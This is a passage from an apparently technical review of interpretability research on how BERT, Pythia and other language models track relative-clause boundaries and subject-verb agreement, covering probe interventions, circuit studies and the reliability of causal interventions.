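The type-specific part is harder to establish. Imprecise probes alone would not make matched directions work better. Suppose, for example, BERT's later layers read the boundary of every clause type along a single direction s. The probe for object clauses might give 0.8s + 0.6n and the probe for passives 0.8s + 0.6n′, where n and n′ are irrelevant directions perpendicular to s. Moving a vector by a distance d along either probe's direction moves it by 0.8d along s, so both pushes would have the same effect on any given sentence.

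However, a difference in the length of the push could produce the gap. AlterRep multiplies the vector's existing component, so a masked verb's vector moves less if it is near a probe's plane than if it is far away. The table shows the effect of an inward push with α = 4 along one direction.

| Probe's reading before the push | Component before | Component after | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
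| Clearly outside | −0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Barely outside | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Inside, by mistake | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A probe trained on passive relative clauses will probably place the vector for the blank after an object relative clause closer to its separating plane, and more often on the wrong side, than a probe trained on object relative clauses would. Using the passive-trained probe to push that vector would then move it a shorter distance and have less effect on agreement, even if BERT used the same boundary representation for all clause types. Moving every vector by the same fixed distance would remove this difference in distance.

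The shared representation did not appear to extend to other embedded clauses, since neither push changed the verb in control sentences with a complement clause, such as "The bankers knew the officer [MASK] nice". The probes could have found a representation common to all embedded clauses, because it would have separated the words in the probes' training sentences just as well.

But these control sentences are a weak test of whether they did. "Bankers" already has its own verb, and "the officer" is right next to the blank, so the verb might still agree with "officer" after a successful outward push. A better test would be to train probes on complement clauses like this one and use the probes' directions to push the skater's verb.

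### What grammar predicts for each type

Averaging over clause types also hides a problem with the prediction. Ravfogel and colleagues expect errors in all five types, but strict grammar predicts them only in the two object types. If the clause has a second verb, that verb agrees with the inner noun only in an object clause, as in "The skater that the officers love and admire is happy". In "The officers that love the skater and admire the coach are nice", "admire" agrees with the outer noun, "officers".

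The table applies the same reasoning to all five types, using versions of the skater sentence.

| Sentence | A verb inside the clause agrees with | Number shown by the verb already there | Should an inward push cause errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skater *that the officers love* [MASK] happy | officers | Plural (misleading) | Yes |
| The skater *the officers love* [MASK] happy | officers | Plural (misleading) | Yes |
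| The skater *that is loved by the officers* [MASK] happy | skater | Singular (helpful) | No |
| The skater *loved by the officers* [MASK] happy | skater | None | No |
| The skater *that loves the officers* [MASK] happy | skater | Singular (helpful) | No |

An outward push should not change the verb's number in the last three rows either. The fourth row is slightly odd because a reduced passive has no place for "is" or "are", but its understood subject is still the skater.

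Ravfogel and colleagues report probe accuracy for each clause type but combine the types when reporting changes in agreement error. The average rise of 14 points could therefore reflect very different behaviour. If the rise came entirely from the two object types, error in those types rose by about 35 points (14 × 5/2), and BERT was following the grammar fairly closely. If error rose equally in all five types, three fifths of the rise came from sentences in which grammar predicts no change. Both calculations assume that each type contributed the same number of sentences with attractors.

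Even a perfect push would probably not make every verb after an object clause agree with the inner noun, because models also make mistakes on verbs inside the clause, as Goldberg and *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* found. So a 35-point rise in the object types would be closer to the maximum than it looks.

An equal rise in all five types would instead suggest that the inward push makes BERT rely more on the nearest noun. The attractor is the noun nearest the blank in every row of the table. In the last three rows it is right next to the blank, so if this explanation is right, errors there should be at least as common as after object clauses.

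Separate results for the mismatched pairings would be even more useful, especially for directions from active subject clauses. In "My cousin that liked the book hated movies", both verbs have "cousin" as their subject, so a probe can't use the subject to tell them apart. Distance from the subject doesn't help much either, because verbs outside the clause can be nearer to it or further from it than the verb inside. "Liked" is two words after "cousin" in this sentence, but only one word after it in the control, "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". "Hated" is five words after it in both. If directions from these clauses still made BERT prefer "are" in the skater sentence, the boundary itself would be the most likely cause.

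Grammar also predicts that pushing along object-clause directions will cause no errors after active subject clauses. In total, it predicts errors in 8 of the 20 mismatched pairings and 2 of the 5 matched ones, or 40% of each. Including sentences that should not change therefore does not by itself explain the weaker effect of borrowed directions.

### A second cue to the subject's number

Even with separate results for each type, a small effect after active subject clauses would be hard to interpret. In "The skater that loves the officers [MASK] happy", the verb "loves" also shows that the skater is singular. BERT could use it to choose "is" even if an inward push would otherwise cause an error.

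When Hao and Linzen reversed the encoding of number in the subject's vector, this second cue kept agreement intact. Reversing the encoding in both words' vectors also had no effect on agreement. They conclude that BERT encodes the subject's number across several positions when the sentence contains more than one cue.

This explanation is probably incomplete. Hao and Linzen mention no exception for the input layer, where number can't have spread because the words haven't yet exchanged information. A simpler explanation may be that the directions they used came from the vectors of subjects. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and masked verbs. If visible verbs also differ from nouns, the reversal may have changed the number encoded in "skater" but not in "loves". Repeating the test with directions from visible verbs would show whether reversing both words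 is enough.

BERT still had a correct cue after the reversal, and it might also have one after a boundary push. Active subject clauses and passives with "that is" both contain a verb that agrees with the head noun. If an inward push had no effect in these sentences, BERT might be following the grammar, or the cue from that verb might be hiding a greater reliance on the nearest noun.

Object clauses have the opposite problem, since "love" agrees with the attractor and favors the wrong number for the main verb. A large effect there could come partly from BERT copying the number of the nearest verb.

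Reduced passives avoid both problems. In "The skater loved by the officers [MASK] happy", the attractor is right next to the blank and no other verb shows number. If the inward push caused errors here, the nearest noun would be the likely reason. If it caused errors after object clauses but not here, that would be strong evidence against the nearest-noun explanation.

### Shared words and word order

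The five sets of directions might work on each other's sentences because the training sentences are alike in ways unrelated to clause boundaries. For example, Ravfogel and colleagues matched the vocabulary across types. But shared vocabulary does not explain the effect on agreement very well, because the test sentences came from different templates and the blank has no word of its own in the input. The absence of "and" could also help all five sets of probes, but it does not explain errors that occur only with attractors any better.

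Word order is a more plausible explanation. In all five types, the verb inside the clause is close to its subject, even if that subject is implied, and the main verb is further from its subject. Directions that partly encode this distance could work across types, so the transfer test does not rule out that the model relies more on the nearest noun.

Prasad and colleagues also used extra training to measure how similarly LSTM language models treat the five types of relative clause. They trained each of 75 networks further on 20 sentences of one type, then measured how much this raised the probability it assigned to 50 new sentences of each type. Training on one type raised the probability of sentences with other types of relative clause more than that of control sentences with nearly the same words.

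Among the relative clauses, similarity depended slightly more on matching in voice (both object clauses or both passives) than on matching in whether the clause was shortened. In the networks, "The conspiracy the employee welcomed" was thus closer to "The conspiracy that the employee welcomed" than to "The conspiracy welcomed by the employee". If BERT is similar, directions taken from one clause type and applied to another should work best between the two object types and between the two passive types.

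But Prasad and colleagues also found that a network can group relative clauses together without having learned anything about them. They measured the strength of a group as

improvement on other sentences in the group / improvement on sentences outside it

and compared the trained networks with networks whose only training was the 20 extra sentences. For a single clause type, or for clauses that were all shortened or all full, the ratio was higher in the trained networks. For relative clauses as a whole, it was no higher than in the untrained ones. No word appears in all five types and only there, but "and" appears in every control sentence, and Prasad and colleagues suspect that the untrained networks relied on its absence. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that the trained LSTMs recognised relative clauses as a class.

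The finer differences between clause types may not require grammar either. Kodner and Gupta repeated the experiment with their model that counts sequences of up to four words. Its average improvement was 0.610 when the clauses matched in both voice and shortening, 0.594 when they matched only in voice, 0.575 only in shortening, and 0.572 in neither. The differences are small but follow the same order as in the LSTMs, with voice mattering more than shortening.

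Prasad and colleagues also expected networks to make verbs agree more accurately after object clauses if they represented those clauses more like other relative clauses, since they could then learn from more examples. They found no significant correlation between this similarity and accuracy. The transfer result in BERT is stronger evidence of sharing between clause types, because pushing along directions from one clause type changed agreement in sentences with another.

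Goldberg's results give little reason to assume that models use a separate boundary record for clauses without "that". Within object relative clauses, BERT-base was almost as accurate on the main verb without "that" as with it. This is a fairer comparison than the one Linzen and colleagues reported in 2016, in which an LSTM made far more errors when the relative clause had no introductory word. That difference might suggest separate records, but the two groups of sentences also contained different clause types. Clauses with an introductory word include active subject clauses, whose verb agrees with the head noun, while those without one are typically object clauses, whose verb often agrees with the attractor.

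There is some evidence that newer models represent clause types differently. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) estimates roughly how many independent directions are needed to describe the variation among a model's hidden vectors. In every model tested, this number was lower for sentences with active subject clauses than for those with object clauses. The difference could reflect the shorter distance between the head noun and the gap in subject clauses, or their more usual word order. It doesn't show that the models mark the ends of these clauses differently.

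### Gaps in relative clauses and questions

Relative clauses may also share a mechanism with other clauses that contain gaps. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is understood as the object of "liked", just as "the boy" is in "The boy who the man liked was happy". Linguists call the displaced word or phrase the filler of the gap.

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested seven constructions of this kind in three Pythia models, which read from left to right and have 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentence beginnings that differ in whether they contain a filler. "The boy who the man liked" can continue with "was", while "The boy and the man liked" needs a continuation such as "him". They took a vector b from one beginning and a vector s from the same position in the other, and replaced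 b with

b + (s·a − b·a)a

Here a is a unit vector. The new vector is the same as b except that its component along a comes from s. AlterRep gets its directions from probes, but this method, distributed alignment search, trains a so that the replacement switches the model's prediction from one continuation to the other. A successful switch after "The boy and the man liked" makes "was" more likely, as if a relative clause had just ended.

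Boguraev and colleagues found that filler-gap directions from some constructions also worked on others, and much better than on two control tasks. One control was agreement across an object relative clause, as in "The boy that the man liked is" and "The boys that the man liked are". The directions had little effect on the choice between "is" and "are", so they evidently do not encode the subject's number. The study did not test whether moving the end of the relative clause changes which noun the verb agrees with.

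Relative clauses shared less with the other constructions than most constructions did. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that relative clauses are common enough in the training text for the models to develop a separate mechanism, and that they differ grammatically because they attach to a noun. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it rests on only seven constructions, but it fits the finding that the boundary pushes in BERT affected relative clauses and not complement clauses. All the relative clauses in the Pythia study had object gaps, so that study can't show how much the five types share with each other.

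Transfer was also weaker when the filler changed from a person to a thing, for example from "who" to "what", even though the sentence structure stayed the same. Weaker transfer between two sets of sentences therefore does not by itself show that a model analyses their grammar differently. Borrowed directions may have worked less well in BERT partly because only some clause types contain words such as "by" and "that".

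*Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) found partial transfer between questions and topicalization in a much smaller model trained on about 100 million words. Topicalization moves a phrase to the front of a sentence, as in "The author, the teacher liked". The scores in the table measure how far the intervention shifts the log odds from one continuation to the other.

| Direction learned from | Effect on questions | Effect on topicalization |
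|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Topicalization directions had 74% as much effect on questions as question directions did, and question directions had 63% as much effect on topicalization as topicalization directions did. Similarly, in BERT, directions for one type of relative clause also affected other types, but less strongly. But distributed alignment search trains each direction to change predictions for its own construction, which gives it an advantage on that construction. Ravfogel and colleagues trained their probes without using BERT's predictions, so this bias can't explain why directions in BERT worked better on their own clause type.

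Two other recent studies support a partly shared mechanism. *Perturbation* (2026) uses a different method and finds a common core across filler-gap constructions, with the least transfer to and from topicalization. Transfer was especially strong between "who" questions and sentences like "Who the man liked was the boy". *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) examines sentences where grammar restricts gaps, including some with two verb phrases joined by "and". It describes a general filler-gap mechanism that models block to different degrees, depending partly on the content of the joined verb phrase. Because the same mechanism can have different effects in different sentences, a smaller effect doesn't necessarily indicate a separate mechanism.

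Comparing languages helps separate shared grammar from shared vocabulary. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used fifteen languages and four models. Directions that controlled agreement or gaps in one language also did so in others, and transfer was stronger between languages with more similar grammar. Directions for one construction had much less effect on the others. Shared English words therefore can't be the only reason such interventions transfer. Shared word order could still explain the transfer, since languages with similar grammar often order their words similarly.

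Their agreement sentences had prepositional phrases between the subject and verb, as in "The men near the cabinet are", so they did not test relative-clause boundaries. A multilingual model would allow a much stricter transfer test than the one in BERT. In Japanese and Chinese, a relative clause comes before its head noun, so training sentences in those languages would share neither words nor word order with "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy". If an inward push along boundary directions learned from them still made "are" more likely, the effect would be very unlikely to come from similarity between the training and test sentences.

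## What circuit studies find at the clause boundary

Ravfogel and colleagues started from clause labels, then tested whether the directions their probes found affected the verb. Circuit studies work in the opposite order, first searching a model for components that change its choice between "is" and "are", then working out what each component responds to. The result is a circuit, a small set of components that together account for most of a behaviour. A record of the clause boundary found this way could not be a by-product of how researchers labelled the probes' training words.

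### Finding components by their effect on the verb

The basic tool is activation patching. Researchers run a model on two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They copy one component's value from the second run into the first and measure how far the model's preference between verbs moves. If the component has the value a in the first sentence and a′ in the second, then

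effect = m(first sentence, with a replaced by a′) − m(first sentence)

where m is ln P(are) − ln P(is). A component that carries the subject's number from noun to verb should have a large effect.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied this idea to Pythia-70M, a left-to-right model with six layers. Single entries of a hidden vector rarely have a clear meaning, so they first trained sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

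x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each direction v is called a feature, f is its strength in this vector, and b is a constant. The list has 32,768 features for a vector of 512 entries, but training drives most of the strengths to zero. The error term is the part of the vector that the features don't capture, which accounts for between 1 and 15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues kept the errors in the circuit as separate components.

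Each feature's effect is an estimate, because patching thousands of features one by one would take too long. The estimate is the difference between the feature's two values, a′ − a, multiplied by the rate at which m changes with the feature, averaged over ten points between those values.

The search needs no clause labels, but people must name the features afterwards by reading the passages where each one is strongest. Annotators rated the interpretability of features from the agreement circuit at 62 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for ordinary neurons. They also tended to describe features by topic ("text about politics") and overlook grammar. A name such as "boundary detector" is therefore a judgement that could be wrong.

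### Two routes across a relative clause

Marks and colleagues searched for a circuit in sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". They describe two routes. In the first, features detect the subject's number and directly promote matching verb forms. In the second, features also detect the subject's number, but features on the word after the subject detect the start of a modifier. The model then moves the number to the last word of the relative clause, where it predicts the main verb.

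The circuit has 86 components. To measure how much of the behaviour it explains, Marks and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average values and computed

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every component has its average value. The result was 0.21, so the circuit on its own reproduced about a fifth of the model's preference for the right verb. They had set a high threshold to keep the number of features they had to interpret manageable. With other thresholds, fewer than 100 components explained most of the performance on agreement, and removing only a few was enough to destroy it. The 86 components are probably important, then, but the two routes are a partial account of how Pythia-70M gets across a relative clause.

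Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found a similar pair of routes in the same model. They trained their own autoencoders and measured the model's preference over 367 pairs of verb forms. One route runs directly from the subject to the last word. The other passes through "that", the word right after the subject, where a singular feature and a plural feature have opposing effects on the verb. They also wrote 200 pairs of longer sentences, such as "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for". In these too, all the important features were on the subject, "that" or the last word. The agreement between the two studies is encouraging, although Solinsky and Pakhomov reused some of the earlier study's sentences.

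Information other than number also seems to pass through "that". Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, traced negation in the larger Pythia-1B with sentences like "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", which can continue with "any" because of the "no". The information moved to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the late layers. Early in training, the model moved it directly to the last word, and only later did it start moving it through "that".

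Every relative clause in these studies' agreement sentences begins with "that". In a clause without it, such as "The skater the officers love", the word after the subject is "the", which is a much weaker sign that a relative clause has begun. BERT handles such clauses almost as well as those with "that", so it would be useful to know whether Pythia still stops at the next word or relies on the direct route.

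### Clause boundary or modifier boundary

The circuit for relative clauses largely overlaps with the circuit for prepositional phrases that modify the subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Marks and colleagues found that the two circuits shared over 85% of their features, and that many of the shared features detected both "that" and prepositions. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found the two-step route in both kinds of sentence.

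Some overlap is inevitable because both tasks begin with a noun's number and end with a verb form. The same is true of simple agreement ("The parents are") and of agreement inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like", where the verb tested is "like"), but the overlap with those circuits was smaller. This fits Finlayson and colleagues' finding that models use similar sets of neurons for sentences with similar structure. The comparison is slightly unfair, however, because Marks and colleagues used a threshold twice as high for simple agreement and for agreement inside the clause, which leaves fewer features to share.

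BERT's boundary subspace might mark the edge of any modifier, not just a relative clause. The probes would not have revealed this, because their control sentences used "and" and had no prepositional phrase attached to the subject. A direction for "inside a modifier of the subject" would have separated the training words just as well as one for "inside a relative clause". The pushes left the sentences about bankers unchanged, but that doesn't rule this out, because "the officer [MASK] nice" completes the meaning of "knew" and modifies no noun.

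This possibility makes "The farmer near the parents [MASK] happy" harder to use as a control. If an inward push produced "are" in that sentence, BERT might be relying on the nearest noun, but it might also have a single record for all modifiers and now treat the blank as part of "near the parents". A better test would train probes on prepositional phrases and push along their directions in the skater sentence. If "are" became more likely, and equally long pushes along other directions had no such effect, BERT would probably be using the same record for prepositional phrases and relative clauses.

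The features in Pythia-70M also respond to the start of a modifier, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues trained their probes for BERT's boundary subspace on every word inside the clause. A left-to-right model can detect the start of a relative clause at "that", but it can't reliably detect where the clause ends until it has processed later words.

### One attention head carries the number

Constructions can share features even if different parts of the model carry the subject's number to the verb. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) points out that causal studies have mostly compared constructions word by word and have rarely tested whether the constructions use the same attention heads. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, answer this question for Pythia-1B, where they reduced subject-verb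 agreement to one attention head and 18 neurons. A neuron here is one of the 8,192 intermediate values each layer computes to update a word's hidden vector.

Ten of the neurons act at the subject, where they are strongly active on plural nouns and close to zero on singular ones. The attention head, in the fourteenth of sixteen layers, carries the subject's number to the last word before the verb. The remaining eight neurons act at that word. Three of them increase the model's preference for the correct verb form, and five reduce it. When Yao and colleagues set those five to their average values, the preference grew by 25%.

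They tested the circuit with two measures based on the gap G, the average of ln P(correct form) − ln P(wrong form). Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when the circuit's components take their average values:

necessity = (G − G after averaging) / G

Sufficiency asks how far the model moves towards the opposite verb when the circuit's components take their values from a sentence whose subject has the other number:

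sufficiency = (G − G after swapping) / (G − G of the other sentence)

Both gaps treat the first sentence's verb as the correct form, so the other sentence's gap is negative. For prepositional phrases, the gap was 3.48 for the first sentence and −3.48 for the other. Averaging lowered the first sentence's gap to 0.76, a 78% drop, so necessity was 78%. Swapping lowered it to −2.29, a drop of 5.77. The two sentences' gaps differ by 6.96, so sufficiency was 5.77/6.96, or 83%.

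Yao and colleagues selected the components using only sentences with prepositional phrases, then tried them on other types.

| Words before the verb | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia sentences, such as "The origins of Imagism" | 73% | 82% |

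The circuit worked about as well across relative clauses as on the sentences used to find it. When Yao and colleagues took its values from object-clause sentences and put them into sentences with prepositional phrases, the verb preference moved 95% of the way to the opposite number. The reverse transfer moved it 72% of the way. In Pythia-1B, the same head therefore carries number across both kinds of modifier, so a boundary record specific to relative clauses seems less necessary, at least for this step.

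This head also gets some of its information about grammatical number from the preposition. The route from the preposition to the last word had about half the effect of the route from the subject and developed only late in training.

The circuit failed in one case, when adding an adverb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", reduced sufficiency to 42%. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons near the verb may work only directly after a noun phrase. This can't be the full explanation, because sufficiency was 80% for "The guard that the doctor liked", which ends in a verb.

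The relative clauses contained only singular nouns and past-tense verbs, which is a more important limit for the skater sentence. The noun in the clause was an attractor only when the subject was plural, as in "The guards that the doctor liked". No sentence had a singular subject with a plural attractor, the combination that generally causes more errors.

### How the model picks the noun

A circuit that moves the subject's number to the verb has to take it from the right noun, and a record of the clause boundary would be most useful at this step. Yao and colleagues divide the task into storing the subject's number, moving it and choosing the verb form, but they don't explain why the head draws on "guard" instead of "doctor". Pythia-1B seems to go wrong at this step. It was right on 94.8% of the pairs with prepositional phrases, and all its errors on them involved an attractor.

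These experiments make it hard to study how the model chooses which noun the verb agrees with, because the two sentences in each pair differ only in the subject's number. A component that records only that the relative clause has ended would have the same value in both sentences, so a′ − a would be zero and patching it would have no effect, however heavily the model relies on it. The modifier features that Marks and colleagues found must therefore also vary with the subject's number, like Solinsky and Pakhomov's singular and plural features on "that".

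Replacing component outputs with their averages has the same weakness. In sentences built from one template, the relative clause always ends at the same position, so the average vector at that position still encodes the boundary. A circuit can then score well on faithfulness or necessity without including any component that records where the clause ends.

For the same reason, Yao and colleagues' results can't show that the head ignores the attractor. Swapping what the head takes from the attractor had almost no effect, but the attractor has the same number in both sentences of a pair, so the swap could only test whether the attractor's vector carried the subject's number.

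Solinsky and Pakhomov tried to examine the choice more directly. An attention head compares a query, a vector computed from the current word, with a key computed from each earlier word, and it draws most on the words whose keys match best. A boundary record could change the query after "love" so that it matches "skater" better than "officers". Solinsky and Pakhomov used an autoencoder to find features in the query of an important last-layer head, then removed them one at a time. Removing a feature weakened the link between subject and verb by more than half for about 11.0% of the features, but removing a random direction did the same in 11.6% of cases. The autoencoder's features therefore did not show how the head finds the subject. The query may still contain a boundary record that the method can't separate from the rest.

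Researchers found that when the main subject is plural, Pythia-70M copies a plural feature onto every word of the relative clause, not just the last one. This causes errors inside the clause. After "The boys that the mother", for example, the next verb should be singular, but the copied feature makes a plural verb more likely. Removing the feature from the last word before the verb made singular verbs more likely again and eliminated much of the interference from the main subject.

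In this model, the numbers of the main subject and the noun in the clause are thus both available throughout the clause, and later computation has to weigh one against the other. A record of the boundary could affect how much each counts. If BERT works similarly, pushing the boundary would change each noun's influence on the verb without fully switching the verb from one noun to the other, which could explain a rise of only 14 points. But BERT reads the whole sentence at once, so it may not need to keep both numbers available at every word.

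Patching could reveal how a model chooses the noun if the two sentences differed in structure instead of number:

- The skater that the officers
- The skater near the officers

The next verb should agree with "officers" in the first and with "skater" in the second, although only one word has changed. Researchers could repeat the test with "skaters" and "officer". A component that only promotes plural verbs would have the same effect in both versions, while one that helps choose the noun would favour the plural in one version and the singular in the other.

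### Plural marks and singular defaults

Solinsky and Pakhomov tested Pythia-70M, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Nearly all the number features they found in the input vectors were strong on plural nouns and weak on singular ones. They conclude that these models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default.

To compare the two directions, they set the feature on a plural noun to its usual value for a singular noun, and vice versa. For the strongest feature in each model, the table shows how far this shifted the preference between singular and plural verbs, where 1 is the full difference between having a singular and a plural subject.

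| Model | Across a relative clause: plural feature removed | Plural feature added | Inside a relative clause: plural feature removed | Plural feature added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.56 | 0.26 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Removing the feature had a larger effect than adding it in Pythia and Gemma, but a smaller effect in Llama. The evidence that models mark the plural is therefore stronger than the evidence that one direction is easier to change.

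The asymmetry between singular and plural seems to be real in the Pythia models. Yao and colleagues studied neurons without an autoencoder, and all ten neurons at the subject were plural detectors. One, for example, had an average value of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on words that weren't nouns. Near the verb, however, Pythia-1B has neurons for both singular and plural. The autoencoders could also be partly responsible for the missing singular features. They can use only a few features per vector, and they need fewer if they mark only the less common value and the constant b represents the other.

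If BERT also marks only the plural, the average effect of an inward push could hide very different outcomes. The table compares three possible effects of the push.

| Subject and noun in the clause | The verb agrees with the noun in the clause | Plural marks from both nouns reach the verb | No plural mark reaches the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| skater, officers | Error | Error | Correct |
| skaters, officer | Error | Correct | Error |
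| skater, officer | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| skaters, officers | Correct | Correct | Error |

The last column does not fit the results of Ravfogel and colleagues, who reported no significant change in errors in sentences without an attractor. If the push only blocked plural marks, errors would have risen as much in those sentences as in sentences with an attractor.

The other two columns are both consistent with a rise of 14 points. The rise could be 14 points for singular and plural subjects alike, as we would expect if the verb now agreed with the noun in the clause. It could also be 28 points for singular subjects and none for plural ones, assuming equal numbers of each. In that case the push would have let the plural number of "officers" affect the verb without making BERT treat "officers" as the subject. Both outcomes would show that the boundary subspace affects which nouns influence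 the verb, but only the first would match the grammar of a verb inside an object clause. Separate results for singular and plural subjects would distinguish them.

### Pushing the boundary in a newer model

None of these circuit studies repeats the boundary push in a model newer than BERT, but *CausalGym* gives some reason to think that probe directions would work in one. Arora and colleagues used paired sentences such as "The guard that the customers hated" and "The guards that the customers hated". They trained linear probes on number, then moved each sentence's vector along the probe's direction until its value on that direction matched the other sentence's. They measured the effect as a log odds ratio, the change in the log odds between the two verb forms. In Pythia-70M, which was 86% accurate on these sentences, the probe's direction scored 3.38, meaning the odds changed by a factor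 of about 29. A direction trained specifically to change the verb scored only slightly higher, at 3.60, and a random direction scored 0.01.

They also checked how easily each method could produce arbitrary behaviour, by replacing the two verb forms with the unrelated words "dog" and "give". The result was clearest in the smaller Pythia-31M. After subtracting the effect on those words, the probe's direction scored 5.30 on agreement across object relative clauses, and the specially trained direction scored 3.30. So a probe can find a direction that a model uses across a relative clause, but these probes detect grammatical number rather than a clause boundary.

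One task in *CausalGym* comes closer to moving a boundary. It compares "The infant who was brought the sandwich from the kitchen" with "The infant brought the sandwich from the kitchen". In the first, "brought" belongs to a relative clause and "by" is a likely next word, while in the second it is the main verb and the sentence can end. In Pythia-14M, the smallest model, the probe's direction shifted the odds of "by" versus a full stop about fivefold. This is weak evidence, because the model preferred the right continuation only 63% of the time and the direction might only encode whether "who was" had appeared. The task also doesn't involve agreement, so it can't show whether changing the clause makes a verb agree with a different noun.

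Repeating the BERT experiment faithfully on a left-to-right model would require different probe labels. In "The skater the officers love", such a model predicts the main verb from the vector for "love", which is inside the relative clause. A probe trained on the original labels would already classify that vector as inside, so pushing it inward would not move it across the boundary. The labels would instead have to mark whether the next word is inside or outside the clause. The preceding words don't fully determine this, since "love" could be followed by "and admire" as well as by "is".

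Pythia-1B would be a good model for testing this, because the head that carries most of the number information is known. If the boundary helps that head find the subject, pushing the vector for "love" before the fourteenth layer should make the head draw less on "skater" and more on "officers", and make "are" more likely. The same push after that layer should have much less effect. If the verb changed but the head still drew on the same words, the push must have worked in some other way.

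## How far the intervention can be trusted

The inward push is evidence about BERT only if it changes the clause boundary and little else, and the later layers process the changed vector as usual. Ravfogel and colleagues ran control sentences and random directions, and also varied AlterRep's two settings (the number of boundary directions and the push strength α).

### Varying the two settings

The number of directions made little difference to the main results. The pushes had similar effects on sentences with relative clauses, and the inward push did not affect agreement in control sentences without relative clauses at any of the twelve layers. With 32 or 64 directions, however, the inward push did affect agreement in the control sentences when applied to the input embeddings, before layer 1.

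Clause structure can't explain that effect, because before layer 1 the vector for the blank encodes only the blank's position and the fact that it is a blank. The probes at this level receive each word's identity and position, and identity helps them little because words like "book" appear with both labels. The extra directions therefore probably include position, or whatever marks a blank as a blank. Ravfogel and colleagues also suspect spurious information there but did not investigate it. The main experiments avoided the problem by using eight directions.

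Raising α did more harm. At α = 8, and to a lesser degree at α = 6, the inward push also raised the error in the control sentences, though by much less than in sentences with a relative clause. The main experiments used α = 4, not far below this range. A component that crosses the boundary moves by five times its original size at α = 4 and by seven times at α = 6. Mild damage would hardly show in the simplest controls, so it may begin at a lower α than the one at which their errors rise. At α = 1 the intervention only mirrors the vector, so a clear rise in errors there would be more convincing than one at α = 4. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the trends as similar across values of α but give no figures for each value.

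### Vectors that BERT never produces

Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that a large α moves vectors too far from those BERT normally produces. Hidden vectors occupy only part of the 768-dimensional space, because the properties they encode tend to occur together. A push changes eight components and keeps the rest, so it can combine values that never occur together in a real sentence. It can also make the vector too long. If the boundary components made up 5% of a vector's squared length, a push with α = 4 would increase the squared length by 75%, and α = 8 would more than quadruple it.

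*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions regularly produce representations that diverge from the network's natural ones, which can be harmless or misleading. The paper's example of a misleading case is a small network that assigns an input to class A if its score is above zero. The score is the sum of three units, each of which outputs zero when its total input is negative. Grant and colleagues take two inputs from class B and add the average difference between the classes to each, which should turn them into A.

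| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first case, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second case, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both changed inputs count as A, the expected answer, but in the first case the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. A strong push on the masked verb could likewise make "are" more likely through neurons that are not involved in ordinary agreement.

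The harmless case is also relevant to BERT. If later layers respond only to which side of the boundary a vector lies on, α = 4 should have the same effect as α = 1. Errors in the control sentences at high α show that distance from the boundary also matters once α is large enough.

Measuring how unusual the pushed vectors are would not show whether the intervention can be trusted, as Liu and Chen (2026) found in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They planted hidden routes in four left-to-right models with up to 7 billion parameters. The routes were inactive on all test prompts, so Liu and Chen knew exactly which interventions depended on them. On subject-verb agreement, they tried to identify these interventions by their distance from the nearest natural vector. The scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Vectors that acted through the wrong route were often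 closer to natural ones than vectors that acted through the right route.

Liu and Chen had more success by looking at later layers. They recorded the range of each neuron's values in ordinary runs that ended in the same answer, then repeated the intervention with every neuron held within its range and measured how much of the preference for that answer disappeared. In models without planted routes, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range activity, and 0.0% did for agreement.

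Those interventions included adding up to five times the average difference between singular and plural vectors. By a rough comparison, AlterRep with α = 4 is within that range. If typical words on the two sides of a boundary have components of −c and c, their average difference is 2c, and the push moves a word by 5c, or 2.5 times that difference. AlterRep also doesn't choose its directions for their effect on the verb. Methods that train a direction to produce a particular verb are more likely to find hidden routes. In Qwen2.5-7B, 47 to 76% of one such method's successes on agreement relied mainly on planted routes of the kinds that the range test can detect.

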